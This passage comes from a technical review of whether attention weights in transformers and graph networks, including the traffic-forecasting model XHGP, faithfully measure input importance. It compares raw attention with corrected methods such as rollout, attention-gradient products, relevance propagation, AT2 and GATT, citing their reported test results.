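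Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this affects the most prominent input. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its original answer fell. If the confidence rose, the input had been working against the answer. This happened in 31% of cases for Yelp reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images. (The figures are averages over several models and three ways of removing an input.)

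One example is a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified the review as negative, and raw attention could only mark both phrases as if they supported that classification.

To check whether the missing sign was responsible, Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by +1 or −1, according to the sign of its gradient. The failure rates dropped to 16%, 18% and 27%, so the missing sign explains much of the problem but not all of it. The test may also overstate the problem, because it counts only the direction of a change in confidence. A rise from 0.990 to 0.991 when a word is removed counts as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

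Like weights, the lengths of value vectors are never negative, so measuring them doesn't show whether inputs cancel each other. For example, two vehicles might each have a weight of 0.5, with value vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Each contributes a vector about 1.6 long, but the first entries cancel and the average is (0, 1). Removing either vehicle would change the average substantially.

In a forecast, the same input can make one path more likely and another less likely. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb makes it more likely that the car stops and less likely that it drives on. The model XHGP predicts ten paths from one run of its graph layers, so the pedestrian has the same attention weights for all ten.

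### One vector, several inputs

Jain and Wallace suspected that their recurrent encoders had mixed information from several words into each vector, so that the weight on a vector no longer applied to a single word. Suppose 30% of the vector at position A comes from word A and 70% from word B, while the vector at position B is 10% A and 90% B. If a head gives position A a weight of 0.8 and position B a weight of 0.2, word A's share of the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, and word B's is 0.74. An attention map would rank word A above word B, even though word B contributes more to the average.

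In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens, using 408 examples averaging 58 tokens. They calculated how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input token and expressed each response as a share of the total.

| After layer | Median share of a position's own token |
|---|---|
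| 1 | 30.6% |
| 6 | 14.4% |
| 12 (the last) | 10.7% |

In the last two layers, 30% of positions responded more strongly to some other token than to their own. With 58 tokens, an equal share of influence would be 1.7%, and the median token still contributes about six times that to its own position after the last layer. Most of the rest comes from close neighbours, so an attention map of a late layer is blurred but not meaningless, and it is safer to read it as pointing to a phrase than to a word.

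Brunner and colleagues also found that they could recover the original token from 93% of the vectors in the last layer by applying a learned linear transformation and picking the closest match in the sentence. This is compatible with heavy mixing, because a word can be recoverable from its vector even when most of the vector's content comes from elsewhere. Recognizing "waste" at a position therefore doesn't show that a weight there measures the influence of "waste".

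XHGP has this problem only from its second layer on, because it encodes each road user separately.

### Different weights with the same average

Suppose three inputs have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give an average of 2, and so do the weights (0, 1, 0). Everything after the attention layer is therefore the same in both cases, although one set of weights highlights the first and third inputs and the other highlights only the second. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) also give 2.

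Brunner and colleagues proved when such alternatives must exist. Let $n$ be the number of inputs and $d$ the number of entries in each value vector. Changing the weights by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ leaves the average as it was, and the total at 1, if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i v_i = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i = 0$$

The first condition gives $d$ equations, one for each entry, and the second gives one more. If there are more inputs than equations ($n > d + 1$), some non-zero change to the weights satisfies them all. Softmax weights are all positive, so they stay positive if the change is small enough. Any smaller multiple of that change also works, so there are infinitely many alternative sets of weights. In the example, $n$ is 3 and $d$ is 1, and every set of weights $(t,\ 1 - 2t,\ t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 0.5 gives an average of 2.

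BERT's heads have 64-entry value vectors, and the model reads up to 512 tokens. For a 512-token text, there are at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions in which one head's weights could change without affecting its output. Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights that left the output nearly the same, whereas the theorem guarantees that long texts have alternatives that leave it exactly the same.

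Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof ignores how the model computes its weights, so the model may be unable to produce those alternatives. A head computes its scores from queries and keys, and the number of entries in a key limits how varied the table of scores for a whole text can be. (In linear algebra terms, the table's rank can't exceed the key size.) They trained a review classifier with 64-entry keys, sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review. The head could not have produced any of these alternatives, because each needed a more varied table of scores than its keys allow.

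This weakens the theorem as a claim about what a head could actually compute. Wiegreffe and Pinter made much the same complaint about substituted weights. But a random sample can't rule out a reachable alternative, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights may still not be unique.

They therefore also changed the model, giving it value vectors with 512 entries and adding the heads' outputs instead of placing them side by side. On IMDB reviews, with keys of the usual size, this variant was 87.7% accurate, compared with 80.3% for the standard design. With very small keys, both designs reached about 88%. In practice, the trained variant's weights were unique for texts of up to roughly 380 tokens. Unique weights therefore don't seem to reduce accuracy, at least in small one-layer classifiers. Uniqueness alone would not make an attention map faithful, since a unique weight can still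 multiply a short vector or one full of other words' content.

Another response is to keep the model and correct the weights. Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the average. The corrected weights may be negative and need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that such numbers are hard to interpret. They also argue that a faithful explanation must support the claim that different weights would have led to a different prediction, which requires unique weights. Their version, "efficient attention", removes only the part that affects neither the average nor the sum of the weights, so the weights still sum to 1.

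The table applies both corrections to inputs with the values 1, 2 and 3.

| Original weights | Average | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.07, 0.15, 0.22 | 0.82, 0.33, −0.15 |

Efficient attention can include negative numbers, so it is not always a probability distribution. The three numbers in the last row sum to 1 and give the same average as the original weights, but one of them is −0.15. This is a counterexample to Naim and Asher's proof that efficient attention is never negative.

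The second row points to a more basic problem with both methods. All the weight was on the second input, yet effective attention ranks the third input highest and efficient attention treats all three alike. Both methods use only the average and the value vectors, so they can't distinguish between sets of weights that give the same average. This makes the corrected weights unique but discards the information about which inputs the model combined.

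Effective attention has been more informative about BERT, whose vectors have many more entries. It equals raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two differ more as texts get longer. Effective attention also lacks the peak on separators that raw attention has in BERT's middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi's team found from the vectors' lengths.

The theorem rarely matters for XHGP. The model's value vectors have 32 entries and its equations show one head, so the theorem guarantees alternative weights only if a road user has at least 34 neighbours of one relation type within 20 metres. A dense crowd at a crossing might reach that number, but an ordinary street scene would not. The type weights are even further from the limit, because a vehicle has only three of them, for itself, vehicles and pedestrians.

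Even with few neighbours, different attention weights can give the same weighted average. If two pedestrians have the same encoding, their combined weight can be split between them in any way without changing the average. If their encodings are merely similar, moving weight from one to the other changes the average only slightly. In traffic, near-duplicates such as people walking together or cars in a queue are a more realistic worry than the number of neighbours.

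### Information that takes another route

Even if a weight correctly described its input's share of the average, the average might be only a small part of what the next layer receives. In transformers, for instance, residual connections add the attention output to each position's existing vector. If the existing vector has a length of 10 and the attention heads add one of length 1, the weights describe only what went into the added vector. A word that gives itself no weight is still present in its own existing vector. XHGP's direct path from the focal agent's past movement to the decoder has a similar effect.

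The same information can also arrive through several heads. For example, a forecasting model might predict a stop when a score exceeds 1, and two of its heads might each add 2 to the score because of a pedestrian. Erasing the pedestrian's weight in either head lowers the score from 4 to 2, so the model still predicts a stop. Erasing both weights lowers the score to 0 and changes the forecast. Both heads' maps correctly highlight the pedestrian, even though erasing either weight alone doesn't change the forecast.

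Brunner and colleagues cite two 2019 studies, one by Voita and colleagues and one by Michel and colleagues, as evidence that only a few of BERT's heads have a relevant effect on its output. A striking attention map may therefore come from a head that the model could do without. The model may not use the information from that head, or other heads may supply the same information. Removing heads one at a time can't distinguish between these cases, so they must also be removed in groups.

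## Can attention weights be turned into a faithful measure of importance?

Attention weights can be turned into a faithful measure of importance to some extent. Several methods start from a trained model's attention weights and correct them for the problems described above. The better ones predict the effect of removing an input much more accurately than raw weights do. Most of them also add other information, such as gradients or the results of earlier removals, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that the attention weights were informative.

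| Method | What goes in besides attention weights | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout and flow | nothing | mixing of inputs across layers, residual connections |
| Attention × gradient | a gradient for each weight | missing sign, length and direction of value vectors |
| Relevance propagation | the calculations between input and output | the same, plus routes around attention |
| Learned weighting of heads | measured effects of removals | some heads are more useful than others |
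| GATT | the connections of a graph | indirect and repeated routes to a node |

### Following the weights through the layers

A weight in a late layer applies to a vector that already mixes several inputs. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace such a vector back to the input tokens using only attention weights. The first, attention rollout, assumes that each layer mixes its vectors in exactly the proportions that the weights give. It averages the weights over heads and assigns half of every new vector to the residual connection:

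$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of $W^{(l)}$ holds position $i$'s attention weights over all positions in layer $l$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which gives each position a weight of 1 on itself. Multiplying the matrices multiplies the weights along every path from an input to the top layer and adds up the products.

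Suppose a model has two layers and reads two words, A and B. (The weights are made up.)

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Adjusted weight on A | Adjusted weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Layer 1, position B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, position A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The attention weights in layer 2 are 0.9 for word A and 0.1 for word B. Rollout gives word A 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.58 and word B 0.42, because position A already contained a lot of word B after the first layer. Without the residual adjustment, A would get 0.22 and B 0.78, which would rank B first. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that the residual connection supplies exactly half of each vector, which the calculation doesn't check against the lengths of the actual vectors.

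(The share of 0.36 worked out earlier for a pedestrian in XHGP is also a rollout. It needs no residual adjustment, because each node's own vector is already among the inputs that XHGP's type weights cover.)

The second method, attention flow, treats each adjusted weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow between the top vector and a given word. For word A, the route through position A carries at most 0.60 and the route through position B at most 0.05, for a total of 0.65. For word B, the total is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. Each word's flow is calculated separately, so the results need not sum to 1. Flow is also slow to compute, as Abnar and Zuidema's bound on its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

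They tested both on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". In 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with a symbol for an unknown word, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the scores.

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
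|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 (the last) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

(The figures are average rank correlations.)

In the last layer, rollout and flow are far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer does about as well as they do, perhaps because each vector there still belongs mostly to one word. The benefit also nearly disappeared for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on classifying the sentiment of sentences. There, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

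Abnar and Zuidema caution that both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions. They add that in models that read only from left to right, both would be biased toward the first tokens of a text unless one corrects for how many later positions can attend to them. Attention sinks also tend to form at those tokens.

### Adding gradients

Rollout ignores the value vectors and has no sign. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight addresses both. For a model with one attention layer, this gives

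$$\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \alpha_i} = \sigma'(\theta \cdot c)\;\alpha_i\,(\theta \cdot v_i)$$

if we treat the weights as free to change separately. The factor $\theta \cdot v_i$ includes the length of the value vector, and it also registers whether the vector points in a direction that the output layer uses. The first factor is the same for every input. For "fine but dull" the scores are 0.03, 0 and −0.25, in the same proportions as the weight-times-value column of the original table. "Dull" still comes first in size, but now with a minus sign.

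However, a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. In the earlier example, two heads each add 2 to a score, and the model predicts a stop whenever the score exceeds 1. Slightly changing either head's weight on the pedestrian leaves the score near 4 and the prediction unchanged. The gradient of the prediction is therefore zero for both heads, and the pedestrian gets no credit.

### Passing relevance back through the network

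Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a number's relevance among the numbers it was computed from, in proportion to how much each contributed. If a 6 came from adding 4 and 2, two thirds of its relevance goes to the 4. The total relevance is supposed to stay the same at every layer.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined this idea with gradients and rollout. They object that for a given picture, rollout produces the same map whichever class one wants to explain, so a photograph of a dog and a cat has one map for both answers. Their method computes the relevance $R$ and the gradient $\nabla A$ of every attention weight for a chosen class, and then, for each layer, forms

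$$\bar A = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A \odot R\big)^{+}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign replaces negative products with zero, and the mean is over heads. Multiplying these matrices across layers gives the final map. Since the method discards negative products, it can leave out evidence against the class but can't label it as counter-evidence.

They tested it on an image classifier by masking pixels in order of their scores and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. Masking the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, while masking the least relevant first should preserve it. They also measured how much each map overlapped with the object's outline.

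| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |
| The same, without attention gradients | 18.2 | 52.9 | 59.9 |
| The same, last attention layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 59.9 |

The method improves on rollout by 3 points in one masking test and 1 point in the other. The gain is larger for overlap with the object, but overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The practical drawback, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), is that the method needs access to the model's internals and careful bookkeeping for each component.

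*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also passes relevance through the calculation that produces the attention weights. The paper reports that this was more faithful than the alternatives on several language models, including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and on image transformers.

The difficulty is how to share credit between the factors of a product, such as an attention weight times a value. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes the shares depend on the order of multiplication, using the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3 and then the result by 4, the 4 gets half of the relevance, 12, and the 2 and the 3 get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The function is the same either way, and setting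 any of the three numbers to zero lowers the output by 24.

An older variant, CP-LRP, sends all relevance to the value vector and treats the attention weight as a constant. On BERT models for film reviews, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, even though AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete many inputs in ranked order. The benefit of holding the weights constant came mainly from the middle and later layers. One reason they suggest is that softmax gives equal weights when all scores are equal, and AttnLRP then spreads relevance over inputs that may have contributed nothing.

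According to *Revisiting LRP*, neither variant is complete, because existing versions for transformers leave out the encoding of each token's position. Some relevance is therefore lost as it is passed back through the model, which breaks the rule that the total stays the same.

AttnLRP's half is a convention, like the half that rollout assigns to the residual connection. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method depends on such choices and that researchers should report them. It cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

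### Do the highlighted inputs push in the stated direction?

Liu and colleagues ran their direction test on nine methods. A method fails on an example if removing the input it scored highest moves the model's confidence in the opposite direction from what the score implied.

| Method | Failures, simpler attention models (%) | Failures, transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
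| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Rollout | | 43.4 |
| Partial relevance propagation | | 46.1 |
| Relevance × attention gradient (Chefer and colleagues) | | 26.5 |
| Attention × gradient in all layers | | 21.2 |

(The simpler models use recurrent, convolutional or image encoders. The transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answer questions about pictures. Integrated gradients add up an input's gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one. Partial relevance propagation stops at the last attention layer. The last row is a later method by Chefer's team.)

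No method passed every time. On transformers, raw attention, rollout, vector lengths and partial relevance propagation were close to random. Only the three methods that use the gradient of the attention weights had failure rates below 30%, and even the best got the direction wrong for about one input in five. Adding layers to the simpler models raised the failure rate of almost every method.

Rollout also ranked inputs worse than raw attention did. On the transformers, its correlation with the measured effects of removing inputs was 0.11, compared with 0.36 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema found the opposite on their small model, so rollout isn't a safe default.

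Liu and colleagues also tested the gradient's sign and size separately. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a failure rate of 31%. Using only the gradient's sign cut this to 16%, using only its size cut it to 15%, and using both cut it to 2%. Size helps because an input with a large attention weight but little effect no longer ranks first.

These good results are partly to be expected, because the method and the test are closely related. Liu and colleagues removed inputs in three ways, one of which was to set an input's attention weight to zero. A weight times its gradient is the standard estimate of how much that would change the output. This overlap isn't a problem if one wants to know the effect of erasing a weight, but it makes the test a less independent check than it looks.

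### Learning an attribution from attention patterns

One can also let data decide how to combine the weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their version Attribution with Attention (AT2). It scores part $i$ of a text by

$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{ih}$$

where $a_{ih}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to that part, averaged over the words the model is writing, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient that is the same for every text. The sum runs over all heads in all layers.

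Training fits AT2's scores to the measured effects of removing tokens. For each of 2,000 training texts, the researchers blocked attention to a random half of the tokens, repeated this 32 times with different halves, and recorded how probable the model's answer remained each time. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the total score of the remaining tokens and that probability (on a logit scale). Training required about 64,000 runs of the language model, but scoring a new text afterwards takes less than half the time of one run.

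AT2 performs about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new text. Its coefficients worked about as well when learned from a general set of instructions as when learned from the task itself, and those learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences. In a question-answering task where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers.

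Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in AT2. It adds up the scores of separate parts, so it misses interactions, such as two sentences that matter only together. It also relies on attention, which reflects all the words the model might generate next. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, although it generates only one.

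*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a very small network, ExpNet, to predict the probability that a person would mark a token as a reason for the correct label. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from BERT's last attention layer, which are the weights from BERT's start marker to the token and from the token back to the marker in each of the 12 heads. The training labels for hate speech came from people. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those for sentiment and grammaticality, but people labelled the test sets.

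ExpNet learned from two tasks at a time, and Mihaila tested it on the third.

| Task | ExpNet, F1 | Best of 13 other methods, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Grammaticality | 0.468 | 0.356 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 |

These scores measure plausibility, and the comparison gives ExpNet an advantage because only ExpNet was trained on human labels and could choose how many words to mark. The other methods had to mark a fixed number per text, such as three for sentiment. Mihaila defends agreement with people as "a more principled evaluation framework" for high-stakes uses than removal tests, which have the problems with unfamiliar inputs described earlier. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge counts against this defence, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation does most harm when the stakes are high.

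ExpNet also gets no information about how BERT uses its last vectors. If someone swapped the labels in BERT's output layer, so that BERT classified every favourable review as unfavourable, ExpNet would still highlight exactly the same words.

### Paths through a graph

In a graph network, one connection can affect a node in several ways. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced GATT to account for this. Earlier work on explaining such networks mostly averaged each connection's attention weights over the layers.

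GATT finds every path by which information that crosses a connection can reach the target node. For each path, it multiplies the connection's own weight by an adjustment factor, the product of all the weights that come later on the path, and then adds up the results. For the connection from node $i$ to node $j$ and a target $v$, in a network with $L$ layers,

$$\phi_{ij}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vj}\, A^{(m)}_{ji}$$

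The bracket gives the share of node $j$'s vector after layer $m$ that reaches the target. (For $m = L$ there are no later layers, so the bracket is 1 if $j$ is the target and 0 otherwise.)

In an example from the paper, a neighbour has a weight of 0.9 in the first of two layers and 0.25 in the second. The second-layer weight counts in full because it connects the neighbour directly to the target's final vector. The first-layer weight is multiplied by 0.25, the weight of the target's connection to itself in the second layer, because the neighbour's first-layer contribution has to pass through that connection. The score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. Averaging the two layers gives 0.575 because it treats the first-layer contribution as if all of it reached the output.

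Shin and colleagues tested GATT on seven datasets with two- and three-layer networks. They masked one connection at a time and compared its score with the resulting fall in the model's confidence. They also measured how well the scores identified the connections whose masking changed the prediction, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They ran these tests on the standard graph attention layer and on the repaired layer from Brody's team.

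| Measure | Standard layer | Repaired layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with fall in confidence, GATT | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Correlation with fall in confidence, averaged weights | 0.05 to 0.37 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Picking out changed predictions, GATT | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| Picking out changed predictions, averaged weights | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.26 to 0.97 |

They also used artificial graphs in which the right answer depends on known connections. In one, the model must predict whether an infection has reached a node, and the correct explanation is the path of the infection. For the standard layer, GATT scored 0.998 at identifying the relevant connections, compared with 0.879 for averaged weights. For the repaired layer, the scores were 0.863 and 0.472.

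Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" once the weights are adjusted this way. Their figures support this for the standard layer. For the repaired layer, GATT is good at finding the connections that can change a prediction, but its scores do little to predict how much the model's confidence will fall.

The masking is also unusual because, to avoid unfamiliar inputs, it sets a connection's score to zero before the softmax instead of deleting the connection. The exponential of zero is 1, so the connection keeps some weight. With two neighbours whose scores are 2 and 0, masking the first lowers its weight from 0.88 to 0.5. If the scores are −1 and 0, masking the first *raises* its weight from 0.27 to 0.5. The results therefore show how the model responds to a change in its attention, which may differ from its response to losing a neighbour.

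### Did the weights or the added information do the work?

AT2 provides good evidence that the attention weights themselves are informative. Its coefficients can reflect that one head is a better guide than another, but they are the same for every text, so they can't capture that "dull" matters in a particular review. Any difference in AT2's scores between the words of a new text has to come from the attention weights. The weights could still be a proxy for something simpler, such as how recently a word appeared.

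The gradient methods are harder to judge. In Liu and colleagues' results for transformers, raw attention and input gradients were each close to random, while attention times its own gradient did much better. The attention gradient might have done well alone, because it already reflects the value vector and everything after the attention layer. The input-gradient result doesn't settle this, since the gradient of an input is a different quantity. In Chefer and colleagues' method, replacing the attention gradients with the attention weights worsened the results by only about 1 point in each masking test, which suggests that relevance propagation produced much of the improvement there.

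GATT adds information about the shape of the graph. Suppose every node has four incoming connections, including one from itself, and the model has learned nothing, so all the attention weights are 0.25. In a two-layer network, a direct neighbour's connection to the target scores 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125, and a connection two steps away scores 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The nearer connection scores five times as high even though the model has learned nothing. Nearer connections usually matter more, so GATT would still have some success even if the attention weights were useless.

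An ablation by Shin and colleagues suggests that this part is large in some cases. They dropped the adjustment factors and added up a connection's weight each time it occurred on a path to the target. On Cora, a citation network, the correlation for the two-layer model was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the full method and 0.18 for averaged weights. On Pubmed, another citation network, the correlation for the three-layer model was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for the full method and 0.06 for averaged weights, so the adjustment factors mattered much more there. But those factors also shrink with distance when all the weights are equal. Putting equal or shuffled weights through the full formula would separate the two explanations. Their random baseline does not separate them, because it gives each connection a random final score, which discards both the weights and the shape of the graph.

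## Does the weight on a relation type measure how much that type matters?

It does in some networks but not in others. In one experiment, type weights closely followed a gradient-based measure of importance on a network of films, but had no significant relation to it on a network of computer scientists and their papers. The question is hard to answer partly because "how much a type matters" can mean how much a trained model uses it or how much worse a model would be if trained without it, and these two measures can rank the types differently.

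### One weight for the whole network

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network*, introduced the scheme of weighting neighbours within each type and then weighting the types. The types in their model, HAN, are meta-paths, which are fixed sequences of connections. For example, author–paper–conference–paper–author links two authors who published at the same conference. If $h_i^r$ is node $i$'s summary of its neighbours along meta-path $r$, and there are $n$ nodes, the type weight is

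$$w_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q^\top \tanh(W h_i^r + b), \qquad \beta_r = \frac{\exp(w_r)}{\sum_{s}\exp(w_s)}$$

where $q$, $W$ and $b$ are learned. Because the score is an average over all nodes, every node gets the same type weights. XHGP computes separate type weights for each road user, so evidence about HAN's weights doesn't automatically apply to the weights in a single traffic scene.

Wang and colleagues write that a larger $\beta_r$ means a more important meta-path. To check this, they grouped nodes using one meta-path at a time and compared the quality of each grouping with that meta-path's weight. They report a positive correlation on two networks. On DBLP, a bibliography where the task is to identify each author's research area, the conference meta-path had the largest weight and produced the best grouping. On ACM, a network of papers, the meta-path with the larger weight produced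 a slightly better grouping.

This evidence is weak, because DBLP had only three meta-paths and ACM only two. Weights in random order would match the order of performance on both networks about once in 12 tries. The DBLP result is also unsurprising, since the researchers had assigned each author's research area based on the conferences that author submitted to. Even so, *HiSE* (2026), which proposes a way to explain such networks, still describes HAN's type weight as reflecting the importance of a meta-path.

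### Separate weights for each object

XHGP's type-level attention comes from a model by Yang, Guan and colleagues that gives each object its own type weights. They also tested the model on DBLP, giving all the objects random numbers as features, so it had to classify authors almost entirely from their connections.

Papers in this network receive information from conferences, authors, terms and their own previous vectors. Averaged over papers, the weight on conferences was 0.82 in the first attention layer, 0.27 in the second and 0.25 in the third, where all four sources had equal weights. By the third layer, the papers' own vectors already contained information about conferences, so the equal weights there don't show that conferences matter no more than terms.

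To account for this, the researchers multiplied the average weights along each route through the layers. One route from conferences to papers to authors scores 0.82 × 0.64 × 0.25 × 0.57 = 0.075. The same meta-path can take six such routes, which differ in the layers where an object keeps its own vector, and together they score 0.42. The next-highest meta-path, which also passes through terms, scores 0.11.

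Conferences determined the labels here too, so the high score at least matches where the useful information was. The model classified 94% to 96% of authors correctly with uninformative features, so it must have found that information somewhere in the network. This is better evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, but it comes from a single task in which one type was bound to dominate.

The evidence for individual authors is weaker. The model placed the scholar Chen Chen in data mining, although three of his five papers in the dataset appeared at database conferences. His highest-scoring meta-path runs through co-authors, and he wrote all five papers with Jiawei Han, who had published widely in data mining. The link to Han is a plausible explanation for the classification, and removing Han's other papers and rerunning the model would test it.

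### Which level of attention improves accuracy?

If the type weights help a model, replacing them with equal weights should lower its accuracy. When Yang, Guan and colleagues did this to their model, its accuracy on DBLP fell by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on how much of the data they used for training.

That is a small loss for a model that had put 0.82 of the weight on conferences in one layer. One likely reason is that each relation has its own matrix for transforming neighbours' vectors, so a model with equal weights can still favour conferences by making their vectors longer. But it cannot change the balance between types from one object to another.

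Wang and colleagues tested equal weights at each level of HAN. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Simple and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network*, repeated the comparison and got different results. They also tested HGB, a model that computes attention over neighbours of all types at once. The table shows the change in macro-F1, the average of each class's F1 score, in percentage points.

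| Experiment | Network | Equal neighbour weights | Equal type weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, original tests | DBLP | −1.08 | −0.38 |
| HAN, original tests | ACM | −1.60 | −0.18 |
| HAN, original tests | IMDB | −1.26 | −1.48 |
| HAN, later tests | DBLP | +0.16 | −0.40 |
| HAN, later tests | ACM | +0.31 | −0.52 |
| HGB, later tests | DBLP | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| HGB, later tests | ACM | +0.02 | −0.77 |

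(The original figures are averages over four sizes of training set.)

In the original tests by Wang's team, neighbour weights mattered more than type weights on two of the three networks. In the later tests by Yang, Yan and colleagues, replacing neighbour weights with equal ones did not worsen the results, and only the type weights improved them. The later averages may be less affected by chance, because they come from 20 runs with different divisions of the data, whereas Wang's team repeated a simple nearest-neighbour classification ten times.

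Yang, Yan and colleagues conclude that type attention is essential and neighbour attention unnecessary. "Essential" seems too strong for a difference of less than one point. Their case against neighbour attention is stronger. They built a new model that takes a plain average within each type, and adding neighbour attention to it lowered macro-F1 on all four networks they tried. On Freebase, a large network of general facts, macro-F1 fell from 51.9 to 33.2.

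It's unclear whether this would hold for traffic. An author's papers may all provide similar evidence of the author's field, but a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and one walking away from the road call for different forecasts. Yang, Yan and colleagues also noticed that a well-trained HGB model gives similar weights to neighbours of the same type, so averaging those weights could hardly change anything. A forecasting model may have learned weights that differ more between pedestrians.

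These ablations show whether a model benefits from adjustable weights, but not whether it relies most on the type with the largest weight.

### Do the weights follow importance?

Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, tested that more directly. They trained HAN 100 times from different random starting points on each of three networks, with two meta-paths per network. For each trained model, they recorded the weight on a meta-path and that meta-path's share of the total gradient with respect to the features that arrive through it. They calculated Kendall's tau between the two across the 100 runs, and repeated the experiment with a version of HAN that has fixed neighbour weights.

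| Model | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| HAN with fixed neighbour weights | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

All the correlations are statistically significant except the one of 0.05. Jiang and colleagues suggest that neighbour attention can compensate for a low type weight by selecting the most useful neighbours within the type. On DBLP and IMDB, agreement was better when neighbour weights were fixed. XHGP learns weights at both levels, so it resembles the version of HAN with the less reliable type weights.

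Some agreement between a type's weight and the gradient is to be expected, because the weight multiplies everything that arrives through that type and is therefore a factor in the gradient. The same was true in Jain and Wallace's comparison with the simplest encoder. This makes the high agreement on IMDB less surprising and the lack of agreement on DBLP more so.

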